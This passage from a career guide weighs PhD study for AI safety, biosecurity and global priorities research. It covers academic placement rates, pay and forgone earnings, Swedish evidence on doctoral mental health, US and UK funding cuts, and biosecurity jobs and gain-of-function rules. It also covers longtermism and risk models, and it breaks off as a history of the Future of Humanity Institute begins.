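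Philosophy has the best record of what graduates do after the PhD, because a project run by philosophers follows graduates of about 150 programmes. *New Data on the Employment of Philosophy PhDs* (Jennings, 2023) covers 5,998 people who graduated between 2013 and 2023. Forty per cent had held a permanent academic job, 39 per cent had held only temporary academic jobs, and 12 per cent had worked outside academia. The share who eventually get a permanent academic job is probably above 40 per cent, because the latest graduates had had very little time to find one. In a later update covering people who graduated between 2014 and 2024, *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, Jennings found that the permanent placement rate was steady.

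Economists have long had an easier time finding jobs than philosophers, partly because governments, banks and companies hire them, but their academic market has shrunk. Brunet, a blogger, projected from the profession's job listings that there would be about 1,000 openings in 2025, down from 1,477 in 2022. He drew the projection by hand from a partial year, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. He also cites a poll in which 94 per cent of recent candidates were at least somewhat interested in becoming an assistant professor.

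The odds of getting a tenure-track post depend heavily on where a person studies. A 2015 study of 19,000 professors in business, computer science and history, quoted by 80,000 Hours, found that a quarter of universities had trained 71 to 86 per cent of them. If 15 per cent of all PhD graduates get a tenure-track post, and each university in the top quarter produces twice as many PhDs as each of the others, then roughly 29 per cent of graduates from the top quarter get such a post, compared with 5 per cent of other graduates.

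Someone who could get into either kind of university shouldn't expect their own chances to differ sixfold, because selection explains some of the difference. Graduates of the top universities may also want different jobs. Zhao's *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs* analyses the philosophy data on graduates of 150 English-speaking programmes. Graduates of more prestigious programmes were more likely to get academic jobs, and also more likely to prefer them. Zhao also found that people from richer and better-educated families more often earned their doctorates at prestigious universities, and such families can help a graduate through several years of temporary posts.

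### Pay and the earnings given up

Pay after a doctorate varies more by employer than most students realise when they choose a subject. The table gives median 2024 US starting salaries for people who went straight into a job rather than a postdoc. It comes from NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*.

| Field of doctorate | Industry | Government | Nonprofits | Academia |
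|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | $180,000 | $135,000 | $140,000 | $100,000 |
| Biology | $120,000 | $90,000 | $85,000 | $71,000 |
| Social sciences | $129,000 | $97,500 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Humanities | $74,000 | $83,000 | $65,000 | $60,000 |

New postdocs in science and engineering earned a median of $63,000, according to NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation plans*. A biologist who does a three-year postdoc may be in their mid-thirties before earning an ordinary professional salary.

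Safety organisations can pay much more than universities, sometimes to people without a doctorate. Anthropic pays its fellows the equivalent of about $200,000 a year and LASR Labs pays its participants the equivalent of £60,000, while OpenAI's alignment researchers start at $295,000. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, pays its doctoral students at least £21,805, or £23,805 in London, for the year from October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* (2026). The stipend is free of income tax, which narrows the gap somewhat.

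The pay a student gives up depends mainly on the job they would otherwise take. Suppose Priya has just finished a computer science degree in California. She has an offer from a safety nonprofit at $130,000, with rises of 5 per cent a year, and a doctoral place with a stipend of $45,000. Suppose she would pay 30 per cent tax on the salary and 10 per cent on the stipend.

| Over five years | Job | Doctorate | Difference |
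|---|---|---|---|
| Before tax | $718,000 | $225,000 | $493,000 |
| After tax | $503,000 | $202,500 | about $300,000 |

Higher pay afterwards might not make up for this. After five years in the job, Priya would be earning about $166,000. If she finished the doctorate and got the median industry salary of $180,000, she would be $14,000 a year ahead before tax and would need about 30 years to recover the $300,000. With the median academic salary, she would never recover it. But if the degree got her a research post at a frontier company that she could not otherwise have had, paying $100,000 a year more, she could recover the money in five or six years. The financial case for the doctorate therefore depends mainly on the chance of getting one of a small number of very well-paid jobs.

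People who give away part of their income should also count the lost donations. If Priya gave 10 per cent of her pre-tax pay, she would donate about $72,000 over five years in the job and $22,500 as a student. The difference of roughly $49,000 would cover the stipends of nearly three MATS fellows, though not their housing or mentoring. If she lived like a student while working and donated the whole $300,000, she could pay a MATS resident at the bottom of the pay scale for almost two years.

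So by taking the job, Priya would do five years of safety work herself and could fund at most about two years of someone else's. For her, how she spends her time matters more than the money. The balance is different for someone whose alternative is a job with no direct benefit that pays, say, $300,000 a year. That person would give up about $750,000 after tax by doing a doctorate, enough for almost five years of a resident's pay, and could reasonably ask whether the doctorate would do more good than funding the resident.

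For most people, earning less in graduate school means saving less. Savings let a person turn down a bad job, work for a few months without pay, or leave an employer whose behaviour worries them. A student with children, debts or parents to support may not be able to live on a stipend.

### What national records show about mental health

A meta-analysis of 16 surveys with more than 23,000 respondents found that 24 per cent of doctoral students had symptoms of depression and 17 per cent had symptoms of anxiety. About a quarter of the 513 students who responded to a survey at eight leading American economics departments had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety.

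Such surveys can mislead because students choose whether to answer. Suppose a department has 100 students, 20 of whom are depressed. If 60 per cent of the depressed students respond, because the subject matters to them, but only 30 per cent of the others do, 12 of the 36 respondents will be depressed. The survey will give a rate of 33 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. A survey could also underestimate the rate, if depressed students are less likely to answer their email.

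The questionnaires also tend to give depression rates about twice as high as clinical interviews do. A single survey cannot show whether doctoral study made people ill or people who were already ill were more likely to enrol.

Two Swedish studies avoid most of these problems by using national medical records, which cover everyone. The larger one, *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024), followed 20,085 people who started doctorates between 2006 and 2017. It matched each student with people of the same sex and age who earned a master's in the same field and year but did not start a doctorate. It then tracked who collected prescriptions for antidepressants, anxiety drugs or sleeping pills in each year before and after the doctorate began.

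Before the doctorate, the future students collected these drugs about as often as their matches. Once they started, their use rose each year until the fifth, when it was 2.5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, an increase equal to about 40 per cent of the rate in the year before they started. It then fell, by which time most students had finished, but was still somewhat raised seven to ten years after the start. Hospital stays for mental illness, which were rare, also rose.

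Bergvall and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise. Graduating from a master's did not raise medication use in the comparison group, so the ordinary upheaval of leaving university is unlikely to be the cause. Doctoral students also began collecting more of some other medicines, but those increases were much smaller, so more frequent doctor visits alone do not explain the rise. It appeared in every broad field except medicine and health.

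The researchers also compared the doctorate with the sudden death of a parent, which raised use of these drugs by 28 per cent, a smaller relative increase than the doctorate's. In absolute terms, a parent's death raised use by 3 percentage points, slightly more than the doctorate did, although the effect of the death had disappeared by the second year.

The second study, *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024), followed 3,407 Swedish-born people who started doctorates between 2009 and 2011. In a given year, 6.7 per cent of the doctoral students had a diagnosis of depression or received treatment for it, compared with 5.6 per cent of master's graduates and 7.0 per cent of all Swedes aged 20 to 39. The difference between doctoral students and master's graduates appeared only after the doctorate began and reached 2.4 percentage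 points by the fifth year. The records contained one suicide in nearly 17,000 student-years.

Many depressed people never see a doctor, so Keloharju and colleagues estimated how many of the students would have shown symptoms on a questionnaire. They got 10.4 per cent, less than half the rate in the meta-analysis. Bergvall and colleagues thought their own results roughly matched the surveys after allowing for exaggeration in the questionnaires. The two teams disagree about how common depression is among doctoral students, but agree that doctoral study increases it. Their records overlap, so the two studies are only partly independent.

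In a typical group of 100 students, these results mean that two or three more would be under treatment in the fifth year than if all of them had taken other jobs. That harm is real, but much smaller than the surveys suggest. The estimate leaves out students who were miserable but didn't seek treatment. It may also understate the effect in the United States, because Swedish doctoral students are usually university employees, with paid parental leave and the right to change supervisor.

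Among students who were not taking psychiatric drugs just before the doctorate, women were 1.67 times as likely as men to start taking them within five years. Students who had taken them previously were 2.84 times as likely to start again as those who had never taken them were to start. These ratios are comparisons among students, and many of those at higher risk would also have been at higher risk in an ordinary job. Students in larger and academically stronger programmes had lower rates of depression, so this evidence gives ambitious applicants no reason to avoid a demanding department.

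Defenders of the doctorate can reply that the strain comes from open-ended research rather than from the degree itself, which is just where most people encounter such research. A researcher may work for a year on a question that turns out to have no answer, with nobody to suggest what to try next. The Swedish studies can't rule this out, because they compared doctoral students with master's graduates in general, few of whom do research. If so, someone who skips the degree to do independent safety research would face the same strain, probably with less money and fewer colleagues.

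The evidence supports the reply only in part. Doctoral students employed by companies had a 28 per cent lower risk of starting psychiatric drugs than those employed by universities, although both groups were doing research for a degree. Bergvall and colleagues suggest that worry about an academic career may explain the difference. But companies may also set better-defined projects, or hire people who cope better. Surveys link distress to poor relations with a supervisor, insecure prospects and too little control over one's work, which is almost the opposite of too much freedom. A study comparing company and university researchers with the same training would help settle this.

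In the Swedish records, students who took psychiatric drugs were 50 per cent more likely than average to drop out. Some will have left because they were ill, and others may have become ill because the doctorate was going badly. Wehner's promise to himself to reconsider halfway through seems sensible in either case.

### Funding, admissions and visas in 2025 and 2026

Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 leading research universities admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, which was already a year of cuts. Applications from Americans rose by 3 per cent, while those from abroad fell by 21 per cent. If admissions of Americans also fell by 15 per cent, an American applicant's chance of admission fell by about a sixth.

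Miller and Smith work for the association that lobbies for these universities, but the cause they give is plausible. Since early 2025, federal agencies have cancelled research grants, delayed new ones and faced proposals for very large budget cuts. A university that admits a student takes on a cost for five or six years and can no longer be sure a grant will last that long. Some universities now let departments admit students only if they can show where the money will come from. Some have paused doctoral admissions entirely, including in AI.

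Some students who had already started lost their grants, had to find a new adviser or thesis topic, and finished more than a year late. A fellowship that belongs to the student, or a written guarantee of funding for every year, is therefore worth more than it was in 2024.

Most AI doctoral students in the United States are foreign, so changes in visa policy could affect them. People on temporary visas earned 61 per cent of American computer science doctorates in 2024, and 90 per cent of those with definite plans were staying in the country. In 2025 the US government proposed limiting most student visas to four years at a time, and placed a $100,000 fee on some new H-1B visas, the usual work permit for skilled foreigners. Computer science students on temporary visas take a median of 5.5 years to finish, so a four-year limit would force most of them to apply for an extension. Both policies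 were contested from the start, so applicants should check the current rules.

In Britain, the public funder UKRI supported 22 per cent fewer new doctoral students in 2024–25 than in 2015–16, even though it spent 32 per cent more in cash terms, because each student now costs more. The number of new students supported by the council that funds computer science and engineering fell by 38 per cent, from 3,210 to 1,992, although some of its training centres had not yet begun recruiting. The total number of new doctoral students rose by 6 per cent over roughly the same period, so a larger share must now rely on universities, charities, employers or their own savings.

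UKRI plans to keep the number of new students at about the 2024–25 level, except in the arts and humanities, where it will fund fewer, which affects philosophers in particular. It has improved its stipend policy and now promises students at least the take-home pay of an adult on the legal minimum wage. Research project grants, which pay for many postdocs, have become harder to get. UKRI made 3,567 awards in 2025–26, and 19 per cent of applications succeeded. It also paused some funding competitions in early 2026.

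British universities subsidise doctoral training from other income, especially overseas students' fees. According to Times Higher Education's *PhD fees only cover 20 per cent of costs*, doctoral fees cover only a fifth of training costs at some universities, and some of their staff worry that immigration policy will deter researchers. If fewer overseas students come, even for undergraduate degrees, universities will have less money for doctoral places.

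Conditions in continental Europe vary by country, but the salaried contracts common in northern Europe have become more attractive by comparison because they do not depend on a yearly decision by an American agency. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €500 million programme to attract researchers from abroad, though most of the money is for people who already have a doctorate. An applicant whose American offer is good but lacks secure funding could reasonably prefer a slightly less famous European group that pays a salary for four years.

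## Graduate study for biosecurity

The case for a doctorate is stronger in laboratory biology than in AI safety. People can learn to do useful AI safety research at home with a laptop, but learning to study dangerous viruses safely requires equipment, supervision and permission to handle infectious material, and universities are the main places that offer these to beginners. Much of the work of preventing pandemics happens outside the laboratory, though, and the case for a doctorate is often weaker there.

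80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* recommends the field even to people without a strong scientific background. The organization worries most about engineered pathogens, which could cause worse pandemics than natural pathogens could. It rates the problem below AI safety, mainly because it thinks pandemics are less likely to end humanity. But it considers the work less speculative, since pandemics have already killed tens of millions of people and experts broadly agree on many of the remedies.

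### What the work involves

An ordinary diagnostic test looks for one disease, so it misses a new one. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, and software then searches the results for anything suspicious, such as an unfamiliar virus that becomes more common each week. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, does this weekly with wastewater and nasal swabs. Judging by its early 2026 advertisement for a Senior Research Associate, a laboratory employee there extracts DNA and RNA from samples, prepares them for sequencing, checks the quality of the results, records everything and works out why any batch failed. SecureBio's more senior Metagenomics Scientist job involves designing new methods, running pilot studies and training junior colleagues.

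Other people at SecureBio do not handle samples. Jeff Kaufman (2026) writes in *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* that the team he leads processes more than 50 billion pairs of reads (short stretches of genetic sequence) a week. The team wants to cut processing time from about 12 hours to 2, so its engineers work on speeding up software and managing cloud computing. He told applicants that they did not need a background in biology.

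Universities and governments both hire people for sequencing work. A University of Cambridge post, which required a PhD or equivalent experience, involved testing sequencing methods in the field with partners abroad and running training workshops. In 2025 the UK Health Security Agency advertised a 12-month contract to build a national service for sequencing pathogens in wastewater.

Protective equipment and air disinfection work against almost any germ that spreads through the air, including new ones. The best-known new technology is *far-UVC*, short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills germs and seems to be safe for people in the room, though scientists are still studying this. Some people in this area measure how well a lamp or filter cleans the air of a test room, and others talk to manufacturers, regulators and building owners. In August 2026 the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity was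 recruiting indoor air researchers to read technical papers, interview experts, judge whether a technology could work in real buildings, and turn their findings into grant programmes. Blueprint gave people skills as much weight as research skills.

Scientists who develop vaccines and treatments spend more of the week at the lab bench. They grow cells, test whether a candidate antibody or drug blocks a virus, and repeat the tests until they trust the results. Work with the most dangerous pathogens happens in high-containment laboratories, where even entering and leaving takes time. People who lead this research usually have a PhD, while doctors often run the later trials in patients.

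Other biosecurity specialists try to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. Many companies make DNA to order, and careful ones check who the customer is and use software to compare each requested sequence with those of harmful organisms. Staff review ambiguous matches, try to reduce false alarms, and discuss standards with companies and governments. A programmer can learn much of the biology on the job, but someone on the team has to know what a flagged gene does, and that person has often been to graduate school.

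Policy staff write briefings, comment on draft rules and meet officials, often about stockpiles of respirators, limits on risky experiments and similar issues. 80,000 Hours points out that governments control most of the regulation, intelligence and diplomacy in this field, and may be reluctant to give security-related jobs to foreigners. Contractors do some of the practical work. One such job, Pond & Company's *Biosafety Program Scientist IV (Science & Technology)*, includes advising federal agencies and laboratories, and requires a master's degree and travel for half of the year.

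The table compares the requirements for six posts. The far-UVC post comes from Blueprint Biosecurity's 2025 advertisement, *Project AIR (Airborne Infection Resilience) Program Director*, and the managing director post comes from *Managing Director* (2026), a listing by the recruiter EQL Tech.

| Post | Minimum training or experience | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| Senior research associate, SecureBio | Bachelor's and 4 years in a laboratory, or master's and 2 | $90,000–100,000 |
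| Metagenomics scientist, SecureBio | PhD and 2 years, or master's and 5 | $130,000–150,000 |
| Software engineer, SecureBio | Experience building fast data-processing systems | $165,000–190,000 |
| Indoor air researcher, Blueprint | Advanced study or relevant work | $127,000–162,000 |
| Far-UVC programme director, Blueprint | Bachelor's or equivalent, and 5 years of relevant work | $140,000–193,000 |
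| Managing director, Blueprint | 10 years of leadership, no degree named | $200,000–230,000 |

Only one of the six listings gives a PhD as a requirement, and applicants can substitute a master's degree and more experience. However, both employers are young nonprofits, and universities and drug companies are usually stricter.

### Why a doctorate is worth more here

Much of what a laboratory scientist knows is hard to learn from reading. For example, a few fragments of an unusual virus in a wastewater sample could be the first sign of an outbreak, or could have come from a neighbouring sample or a contaminated chemical. Someone who has prepared hundreds of samples, and has been fooled before, will know which checks to run.

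Technicians also get some of this experience, and SecureBio counts years in an academic laboratory towards its research associate post. But technicians mostly run experiments that other people have chosen, so they learn less of the judgement that Gleave values.

Employers in biology also care more about the PhD than employers in software do. A company can test a programmer in an afternoon, but judging whether someone can run a virology project takes months, so managers rely on the degree. In drug companies, scientists without a PhD often struggle to rise beyond a certain level.

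A graduate degree also helps in public health and security. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, a well-known way to meet senior people in the field, accepts people with a master's or doctorate, current doctoral students, and people with at least three years of relevant professional experience. Health agencies often want a doctorate or a medical degree for their senior scientific posts. Security clearance depends mainly on citizenship and personal history rather than degrees, but it only makes a person eligible for sensitive work. The agency still has to want them as an expert, and a degree can help with that.

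A biosecurity thesis finished in 2032 is also less likely to be obsolete than one on the behaviour of today's language models, because biosecurity relies heavily on established sciences such as virology and genomics.

### Why many people should skip it

Biologists often continue training after the doctorate. An American student who enters a programme in autumn 2027 and takes the median 5.8 years will finish in 2033. If they then did two postdocs of two years each, they could apply to run their own laboratory in 2037, though most biologists never get to run one.

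That is a long wait for someone who thinks the danger is growing. Kaufman believes there is a rising risk that an engineered pathogen will spread widely before anyone detects it, because AI systems increasingly substitute for expert biologists. People who agree with him should apply the break-even calculation to biosecurity too, using an estimated date when AI could make such an attack much easier. The result is less severe than in alignment research, since a world with very capable AI would still need disease surveillance and clean air.

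A doctorate also narrows what people know. A student might spend five years studying how one virus enters one type of cell, then join an organisation working on defences against every virus. Blueprint's staff need to know something about ventilation, manufacturing, regulation and budgets, which hardly any biology thesis teaches.

80,000 Hours argues that biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders, managers and operations staff than AI safety does. It thinks that many of the ideas are already good enough to use, and that the difficulty is making equipment in large quantities and distributing it. It gives the example of R21, a malaria vaccine that worked but reached people slowly because of problems with financing, public communication and training health workers. In a slow and heavily regulated sector, someone who can shorten a six-month wait by several weeks does a lot of good.

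Hiring evidence mostly supports this. SecureBio's *Operations Manager* listing includes earlier exposure to biosecurity as a plus, not a requirement. HELGEN, a start-up, wanted an engineer to build disease-detection devices, work that combines biology with small-scale plumbing and airflow. An engineer who has shipped medical devices, or a physicist who understands how droplets move through a room, could be more useful to these organisations than another virologist.

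The field needs engineers, but there are few jobs and most go to people with experience. Blueprint, one of the larger specialist organisations, is growing towards only about 40 staff. A young engineer might do better to spend three or four years at a company that makes air filters, sensors or medical devices, and then move. Engineers also depend on researchers to show that a product is worth building. Results from several important far-UVC studies were due in 2026, and a city deciding whether to buy the lamps will want to see them.

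A doctorate is not clearly the faster route to a scientist's job. For its metagenomics post, SecureBio accepted a PhD with two years of experience or a master's with five. Someone with a two-year master's could therefore qualify seven years after college. The median American biology PhD takes nearly eight years to qualify, most of them on a stipend. However, SecureBio may still prefer applicants with a PhD, and someone with a master's has to find a laboratory that will give them five years of suitable work.

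### Four ways to train

The table compares the usual routes after a first degree. Times and costs are typical for the United States. In Britain, many people enter medical school straight from secondary school.

| | Life sciences PhD | Public health or policy master's | Medical degree | Direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 6 years, then often postdocs | 1–2 years | 4 years, then at least 3 in hospital training | None |
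| Money | Stipend, usually no fees | Fees, with some aid | High fees, then a salary | Salary |
| Best for | Leading laboratory research | Health agencies, policy, outbreak planning | Clinical trials, outbreak response, senior health posts | Software, engineering, manufacturing, operations |
| Main weakness | Slow and narrow | Little laboratory skill | Most of the training is in treating patients | Hard to move into leading laboratory work |

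Leaders of current biosecurity projects have trained in all of these ways. Kevin Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio, has a doctorate in biochemistry from Harvard and runs a laboratory at MIT. Kaufman was a software engineer at Google before he joined the project. Jake Swett, who founded Blueprint, has a doctorate in materials science from Oxford, a field that suits Blueprint's work on lamps and respirators. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is an infectious disease doctor. Donald Henderson, who led the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox, was a physician with a master's in public health.

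80,000 Hours also mentions Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray, who did not have PhDs when their research contributed to the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a set of proposals that influenced the Biden administration's priorities. Nelson was already a medical doctor, though, so her case mainly suggests that a PhD is not the only respected qualification, rather than that people need none.

These are all success stories, but they show that the right training depends on the work. A medical degree is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to improve respirators, since it takes at least seven years and teaches almost nothing about them. For someone who would be happy as a doctor anyway, it offers a secure profession and lasting authority with health officials.

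The usual advice to take a master's for policy jobs also applies in biosecurity. George Mason University teaches an online master's in biodefence, so students can keep their jobs. Johns Hopkins has a PhD track on global catastrophic biological risks, which is closer to biosecurity than a typical biology PhD.

Applicants who choose a PhD should decide what they want from it. Someone who needs laboratory skill should pick the group that teaches the method best, even at a less famous university. Someone who wants the title so that policymakers in Washington will listen has more reason to care about the university's name and to finish quickly. Programmes that are excellent for both are hard to find, and a student who insists on one could easily take seven years to finish.

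### Findings that could be misused

Academics get ahead by publishing surprising results, and in biology some surprising results are dangerous. An experiment that shows how a microbe could become more harmful may attract more attention than one that makes an air filter cheaper. People in the field call knowledge that could help someone do harm an *information hazard*, and it can't be taken back once it is published. Defensive research can produce it too, because a description of what a detection system misses is useful to anyone who wants to evade it.

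The incentive to publish sensitive details is strongest for students. A student who needs two papers to graduate may lose a year by leaving such details out of one, while the omission matters much less to a professor with 80 papers. Students are also the least able to tell a supervisor that the laboratory should drop an experiment.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a project fits this definition. An independent federal body reviews projects that might fit it, normally within 90 days. If work under way may have become prohibited, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

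A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, about the length of a doctorate, so a supervisor's mistake could end a student's project. The government still allows work on essential vaccines and treatments, and the ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves foreign countries or institutions that the government considers a concern.

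Scientists disagree about whether the rules are too strict. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, says agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. In September the research organisation RAND published *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for what counts as high-risk.

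Gronvall's worry has some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese version of the same report, says that the government paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In late July, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had its own rules. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance.

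Following the rules is not enough, since they mostly govern federally funded research. Laboratories that take no federal money can ignore most of them for now. The rules also suggest that journals consider extra review of risky papers but do not require it.

Choosing a safer topic is easier than resisting the incentives later. People who work on air cleaning, protective equipment, or treatments that work against many viruses can usually publish their results in full. Blueprint Biosecurity expects the scientists it funds to make their detection research public. Before accepting a place, an applicant could ask whether the group has ever abandoned an experiment or withheld details because of the risk, who decided, and what happened to the student's thesis. If a laboratory handles dangerous pathogens, it is a bad sign if the supervisor has never thought about the question. Students who get a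 worrying result should talk to their supervisor and the university's biosafety staff before telling anyone else.

### Jobs and funding in 2025 and 2026

Total American spending on biodefence has grown from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. But that total includes a lot besides research, and in 2025 the US government cut much of the work that trains and employs laboratory scientists. Environmental Health News' *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid* reports that the government ended funding for dozens of projects, including work on treatments and vaccines for viruses that could cause future pandemics. It also cancelled $766 million for a Moderna bird flu vaccine, a decision criticised in RealClearHealth's *Bird Flu?* (2025).

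The NIH institute for infectious disease then changed direction. According to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, about a third of its $6.6 billion budget, or roughly $2.2 billion, went to emerging diseases and biodefence in early 2026, but its leaders wanted to move towards basic immunology and illnesses that Americans already have. Gronvall pointed out that few other American agencies could pay for basic research on pandemic threats. The laboratories that depend on this money are among the most obvious places to do a biosecurity doctorate.

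Congress rejected the president's proposal to cut the NIH budget by 41 per cent, but the money reached scientists slowly. According to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped under Trump* (2026), spending ran 44 days behind its usual pace in the 2025 financial year and 42 days behind in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026) reports that the number of new awards fell by 24 per cent in 2025 and the success rate fell to 13 per cent. NIH had begun paying for some grants in full at the start, so the same budget starts fewer projects. If a four-year grant costs $500,000 a year, $10 million starts 20 projects when the agency pays annually but only 5 when it pays up front.

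Vaccine and drug companies face similar uncertainty. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays them to develop products that have few buyers until there is an emergency. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, from the federal office that oversees BARDA, proposes reducing BARDA's budget line from $1,050 million to $654 million. About $105 million of the reduction is salaries moving to another line, so the real cut would be about 28 per cent. Congress may refuse this cut too. But the federal health agencies' own plan would give BARDA $13.7 billion in 2027, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

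Private funding, by contrast, has grown. Blueprint raised $17.5 million in 2025, and by August 2026 its awards to date had passed $95 million. Kaufman's team expected to more than double the amount of sequence data it processes within a year. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of biosecurity work of the kind 80,000 Hours recommends, so many of these organisations would lose funding at the same time if its priorities changed. For now, the growing employers are those least likely to require a doctorate, while the cuts have fallen mainly on laboratories that train PhD students.

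Beginners also have more competition. Science News' *How U.S. public health cuts could raise risks of infectious diseases* reports that almost 20 per cent of the 21,000 people who worked at NIH in 2024 had left by early 2026, and that the health department planned to cut 10,000 jobs. Some of these people have twenty years of experience and want the same posts as new graduates. Ian Simon, who ran the government's office on long Covid until it closed, now directs biosecurity policy at the company Flyttr, according to BioSpace.

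Students who want laboratory training can still get it, but they should check how the laboratory is funded. In the neighbouring field of neuroscience, The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) surveyed the directors of 50 American programmes and found that placing new students in laboratories was a major concern. If a professor's only grant ends in a student's second year and each new application has a 13 per cent chance of success, three applications give about a one-in-three chance of at least one award. Applicants can ask when the current grants end, and whether the department will pay if none replaces them.

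## Graduate study for global priorities research

Someone who decides against a biosecurity doctorate can still look for work at a health agency, a device maker or a nonprofit. Global priorities research has far fewer employers, and the academic ones rarely hire anyone without a doctorate, usually in philosophy or economics. In its 2019 research agenda, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford built the field around the question of how to do the most good with limited resources. A foundation faces a version of this question when it chooses between malaria nets and pandemic defences.

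### Two questions worked through

Philosophers in the field ask how much weight to give people who will live in the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who both worked at the institute, argue that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Their case depends partly on whether a person's date of birth matters. Suppose we count people 1 per cent less for every year that separates them from us. Then one death today matters as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years' time, and somebody in 1526 could have counted one neighbour as worth 145 of us. Most philosophers who work on the question find that absurd. (Economists also discount future money because future people will probably be richer, which is a different and better reason.)

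David Thorstad, another of the institute's philosophers, showed that rejecting this discount is not enough to make preventing extinction overwhelmingly important. Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying out in every century, and each century it survives is worth one unit. The expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4 units. Halving the risk for this century alone raises the total to 4.5. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f units however high the risk is, because a higher risk makes the cut larger in absolute terms but the expected future shorter.

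The table shows how many centuries people gain, in expectation, by halving a 20 per cent risk this century. The gain is enormous only if the risk falls steeply later.

| | Risk stays at 20% a century | Risk falls to 1 in 10,000 a century |
|---|---|---|
| Future people count fully | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| People count 1% less for each year of distance | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Two people who agree about ethics can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 2,000 because they disagree about whether the present danger is temporary. Other philosophers think people who never come to exist lose nothing, so only the living count. Even on that view, cutting the risk by ten percentage points would save 800 million living people in expectation. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis should already spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The far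 future may matter more for deciding how much to spend on small risks than for deciding whether to reduce large ones.

Economists usually begin by writing down what people want and then work out the best policy. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, an affiliate of the institute, imagines a technology that raises living standards by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk each year of killing everyone. He asks how long people should use it before switching it off for good.

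Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of ordinary spending. One more year with the technology adds 10 per cent to spending and has an expected cost of 1 per cent of *v*. People should therefore carry on until

v = 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, so they should start. As they get richer, *v* rises, because extra spending adds less to a life that is already comfortable. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, *v* goes up by 1 whenever spending grows 2.7-fold, and it reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, during which they run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, *v* can reach 10 after four and a half years, with spending up 57 per cent and a total risk of about 4 per cent. Economists routinely use both assumptions. The 10 and 1 per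 cent are illustrations, so the model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for deciding what to do about AI.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a world in which richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth can then lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Thorstad's calculation also depends on whether the danger will fall later, so an economic model can help settle a question in philosophy.

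### Few posts and few funders

According to 80,000 Hours' April 2026 career review, *Macrostrategy research*, much of the field has moved to big-picture questions about AI and the future, and probably only dozens of people work on these full time. Their teams are small and have many applicants. 80,000 Hours now marks its earlier review, *Research into global priorities*, as out of date, partly because some of the organisations it recommended have closed.

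Few funders support the field. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded much of the work at both Oxford institutes described below. It also hires researchers and has given grants to 80,000 Hours, so advice from 80,000 Hours comes from within the same small group of organisations.

Reliance on a few donors is a particular problem in this field because the donors are also among the main readers. A study of how to do the most good may conclude that its funder has backed the wrong cause. Researchers in fields such as virology don't usually have to tell their funders that. Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving punishes disagreement, and it supported an institute that published sceptics such as Thorstad. But a researcher who fell out with it would have few other places to apply for funding.

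### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project. The institute's fullest history is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg was a researcher there and writes openly as an insider, so other people in the university might describe the same events differently.

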